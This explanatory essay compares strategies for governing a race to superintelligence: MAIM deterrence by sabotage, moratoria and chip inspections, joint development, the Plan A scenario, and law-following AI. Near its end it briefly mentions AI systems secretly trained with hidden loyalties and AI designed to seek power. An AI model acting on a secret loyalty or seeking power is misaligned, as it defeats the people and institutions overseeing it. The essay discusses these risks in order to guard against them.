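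A democratic winner could be a problem for countries outside the race even if it behaved well at home. The New Indian Express notes that every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow a country in third place, such as India. Indians would have to trust the leading country without sharing its lead or having a vote on it.

Trying to win first therefore gives rivals more reason to race and relies on the winner to restrain itself. The most reassuring parts of the proposal are the offer to share benefits and the laws against abuse. Neither requires a race, and a democracy could start on both now.

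### Threatening to sabotage each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose deterrence instead. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate them with superintelligence. Rivals could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The threat of such attacks should deter every state from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggest that states agree on which actions would bring which response, and build data centres far from cities.

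If MAIM worked, a state would gain little by racing towards something its rivals wouldn't let it finish, and no state would end up dominating the rest. MAIM also doesn't require states to trust each other.

Critics doubt that states could make this threat as reliable as the nuclear one. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack that it knows has happened, whereas under MAIM it has to act before the event it fears, on evidence that may be wrong. The critics include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, as well as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has set out changes that he thinks MAIM would need.

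Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is secretly close to superintelligence. Suppose also that spies would detect 80 per cent of real projects, but would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. By Bayes' rule, about 70 per cent of their alarms would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually bomb a data centre that was not being used to build superintelligence.

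States would also need a red line, a point at which they would attack. This is hard to set because AI becomes more capable gradually, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. If the line is at the last step before superintelligence, the state that set it may have no time to respond. If it is much earlier, it could forbid work that companies consider ordinary and profitable, and a rival might cross it without realising. If a government keeps its line secret so that it can decide later, the line will not deter anyone.

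Sabotage may also fail. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places and repair what an attacker damages. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a well-funded project could use large numbers of AI workers to fix its own security flaws. States with strong cyber forces have rarely carried out very damaging cyberattacks, even during wars. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, states could threaten only missile strikes. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and eventually a developer might not need a large data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI down for a while but not to stop it.

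MAIM also requires important governments to believe in it already. A president who thought superintelligence was science fiction would see a new data centre as an ordinary investment and wouldn't expect anyone to start a war over it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that states threatening each other would want AI that could defeat a powerful enemy, which might encourage designers to build AI that seeks power. They can't say whether this effect would be larger than that of a long standoff leaving more time for alignment research.

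Supporters can reply that a threat doesn't have to be certain. A one-in-three chance of losing a $100 billion data centre would make most governments hesitate. They can also point out that Katzke and Futerman expect preventive attacks even without such a doctrine. Rivals who would be tempted to attack anyway are probably safer if they discuss red lines first. This gives them a good reason to talk about sabotage, though less reason to rely on it.

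Even if MAIM worked, governments could still use AI on their own citizens, as long as the AI stayed below the level that worried other states.

### Agreeing to stop

States could instead agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to do it safely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on building it until scientists broadly agreed that this was safe and the public supported it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said superintelligence should not be built until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

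The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that if the United States stopped alone, China would gain an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. This is a strong objection to an American pause that China ignores, but a much weaker one to an agreement that would make Alibaba stop too, if the United States could check that it had.

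MIRI's researchers have drafted an agreement of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using safe existing AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks AI chips. The agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

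Amodei describes a more gradual approach, with four levels of coordination with China, according to The New Indian Express. The levels begin with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and end with a full pause. A speed limit on AI that improves itself falls in between, modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. The easier levels could build some trust, but a ban on biological weapons would do almost nothing to slow a race to superintelligence.

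A moratorium would weaken the reason to race more than the other strategies would, because no state could reach superintelligence first while the moratorium lasted. It would also prevent a new winner from dominating the world. But any country that was behind when it signed would have to accept staying behind. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

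### What inspectors could see

Satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement that way. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The article compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

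Inspectors with access to companies and data centres could see more:

| What inspectors examine | What it could show | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, cooling and construction | Where the large data centres are | What the chips are doing |
| Factory records and chip serial numbers | How many advanced chips exist and who has them | Smuggled chips, or chips from before the count began |
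| Traffic between chips | Signs of a large training run, in which chips exchange a lot of data | Training that developers have redesigned to need less traffic |
| Records of past computing | Whether the declared work really took place | Work at sites that nobody declared |
| Interviews with staff | Why a company is doing something | Anything that loyal or frightened staff conceal |

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should keep records of the models they train, so that inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a country secretly used 2 per cent of its declared chips for forbidden training, inspectors who examined 200 at random would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). But they would find nothing if the country used only chips it had never declared. Counting chips as they leave the factory therefore matters at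 least as much as visiting data centres.

An inspector who can read a company's training code can also steal it. *Against racing to AGI* treats this as a central research problem and calls for methods that confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms agreements, so advanced AI might help here. For example, two countries could give an AI inspector access to secret code, let it report only "within the limits" or "over the limits", and then erase the inspector. Each country would first have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the AI.

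Inspectors also need independence. Amodei compares his evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but The New Indian Express replies that bank examiners work for the regulator. An AI company would invite and pay its own evaluators, and would keep a narrow power to redact their findings. This arrangement may be enough for a voluntary promise to the public, but a foreign government that feared for its survival would want inspectors the company couldn't choose.

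### Better algorithms and cheating

A limit on chips becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can do more with the same chips. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at a hundredth of the computing power that a dangerous system would need today. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, a run within the cap will be enough to train such a system after about 4.2 years. If the treaty also slows research, so that the requirement halves only every two years, this will take about 13 years.

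This explains why Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as hardware. But research is harder to inspect than chips. A few people can come up with an idea without computers, although they usually need a lot of chips to test whether it works on a large scale. Countries could also lower the cap over time, which would mean asking companies to give up systems that had been legal.

A cheater gains more if everyone stopped closer to superintelligence. Suppose both sides stop when they are 24 months away, and inspectors take four months to discover that one has resumed. If the other side then resumes at once, it is four months behind and has 20 months to catch up, negotiate or impose sanctions. If both had stopped only six months away, the cheater would be two months from superintelligence when it was discovered, and its rival might see an attack as its only option. An agreement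 is therefore safer if states make it early, though fewer people will see the need for one then.

Enforcement is the least developed part of these plans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but concede that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to change a major power's decision. Sanctions work slowly, and a government that expected to dominate the world within months might not care about them. The most credible penalty may be that everyone else would start racing again, since they would want to anyway.

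### Building it together

States that don't want to give up AGI could build it jointly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such development everywhere else and share the benefits. Members would have less reason to race because none would come second.

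A joint project would still need most of the inspections that a moratorium needs, since a member could run a secret project at home with people trained in the joint one. It might also face some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan. Above all, whoever controlled it would have no rival. Requiring every member to approve each important use would let one government block the project, while majority rule would let a group of members turn the AI against the rest. The founders would have to agree on a rule before the AI was powerful enough to impose an outcome on them.

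Less ambitious cooperation avoids this problem. *Against racing to AGI* lists several kinds that states could pursue separately, such as joint research on safety techniques, ways of preventing severe misuse, and protocols for aligning AI. None of them requires states to share control of an AGI. They might make AI safer and build some trust, but a state could take part in all of them and still race to build AGI.

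### Slowing down under Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines several of these ideas in a plan called Plan A. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, says it expected the race to end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe the new scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

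The two countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction". If one broke the deal, the other could quickly disable key data centres and chip factories, as Kommersant's *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ* explains. This resembles MAIM, but the countries would agree on the targets in advance and each would know much more about what the other was doing, so a false alarm would be less likely and neither side would have to guess where the red line was.

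Plan A does better than the other strategies on both counts. A state has less to fear from a rival whose research it can read, and no government or company can easily dominate others that have AI almost as good. However, public research would also help a cheater, because a secret project could begin with everyone's best ideas. The blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* notes that the plan assumes the most dangerous progress depends on large data centres and scarce chips. If better algorithms removed that dependence, destroying the data centres would no longer stop anyone. Having dozens of companies at the frontier would also create more chances for a disastrous mistake.

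Society would still change enormously during the slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. By then, disabling a country's data centres could shut down its hospitals and food distribution along with its AI research. That would make the threat more frightening, but also make a mistake much more harmful. Kulveit and colleagues' concern would also apply, because a government would need its people less if they no longer worked, even if superintelligence were years away.

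The hardest part of the plan is getting governments to adopt it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list. The United States and China have promised an incident channel, which is a much smaller commitment than letting each country disable the other's data centres.

### Limits at home

An agreement between governments would protect them from each other, but it might do little for the people they rule. Limits within a country can help those people whether their government wins the race, loses it or never takes part.

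Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would do whatever their bosses wanted. A law-following system would refuse a president's order to arrest his opponents without charge, as a conscientious police officer would. The president could usually find another officer willing to make the arrests, but the AI system would refuse every time.

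This protection depends on what the law forbids. A government with a majority in parliament might legalise the arrests, and Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about surveillance that was lawful but dangerous. Domestic law also lets governments do many things to foreigners that they may not do to citizens. An AI that obeyed American law might refuse to tap a phone in Ohio and still carry out an authorised attack on another country's power stations. To protect foreigners, it would also need to follow international law, or a rule requiring an outside body to approve any attack.

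Dividing control over an AI's instructions helps only if the bodies that share it are independent. Suppose three bodies must approve any change, and each has a 20 per cent chance of going along with an abuse of power. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.8 per cent. If one president appoints the heads of all three and they always follow his lead, it is still 20 per cent. The number of bodies therefore matters less than whether their heads can refuse without losing their jobs. Outside experts would also need to inspect the AI for secret loyalties, since the approvals would not matter if an engineer had already trained it to obey someone else.

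A one-party state has less use for an AI that follows the law, because its leaders can change the law or ignore the courts. Some of them might still want control of the AI to be divided, since senior officials under a dictator have good reason to fear an AI that answers only to him. An AI that needed several officials' consent could stop one man from ruling alone, though it would probably still be used against the public.

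Domestic limits could also give rivals less to fear, if the rivals could check them. A promise that an American AI would refuse to start a war would do little to reassure China unless Chinese inspectors could confirm that the system they tested is the one in use, and that nobody can quickly retrain it. A government might also hesitate to give its AI such a limit while its rival's AI had none. It would be easier for both to accept the limit together, so domestic restraint may depend on some of the same inspections as a moratorium.
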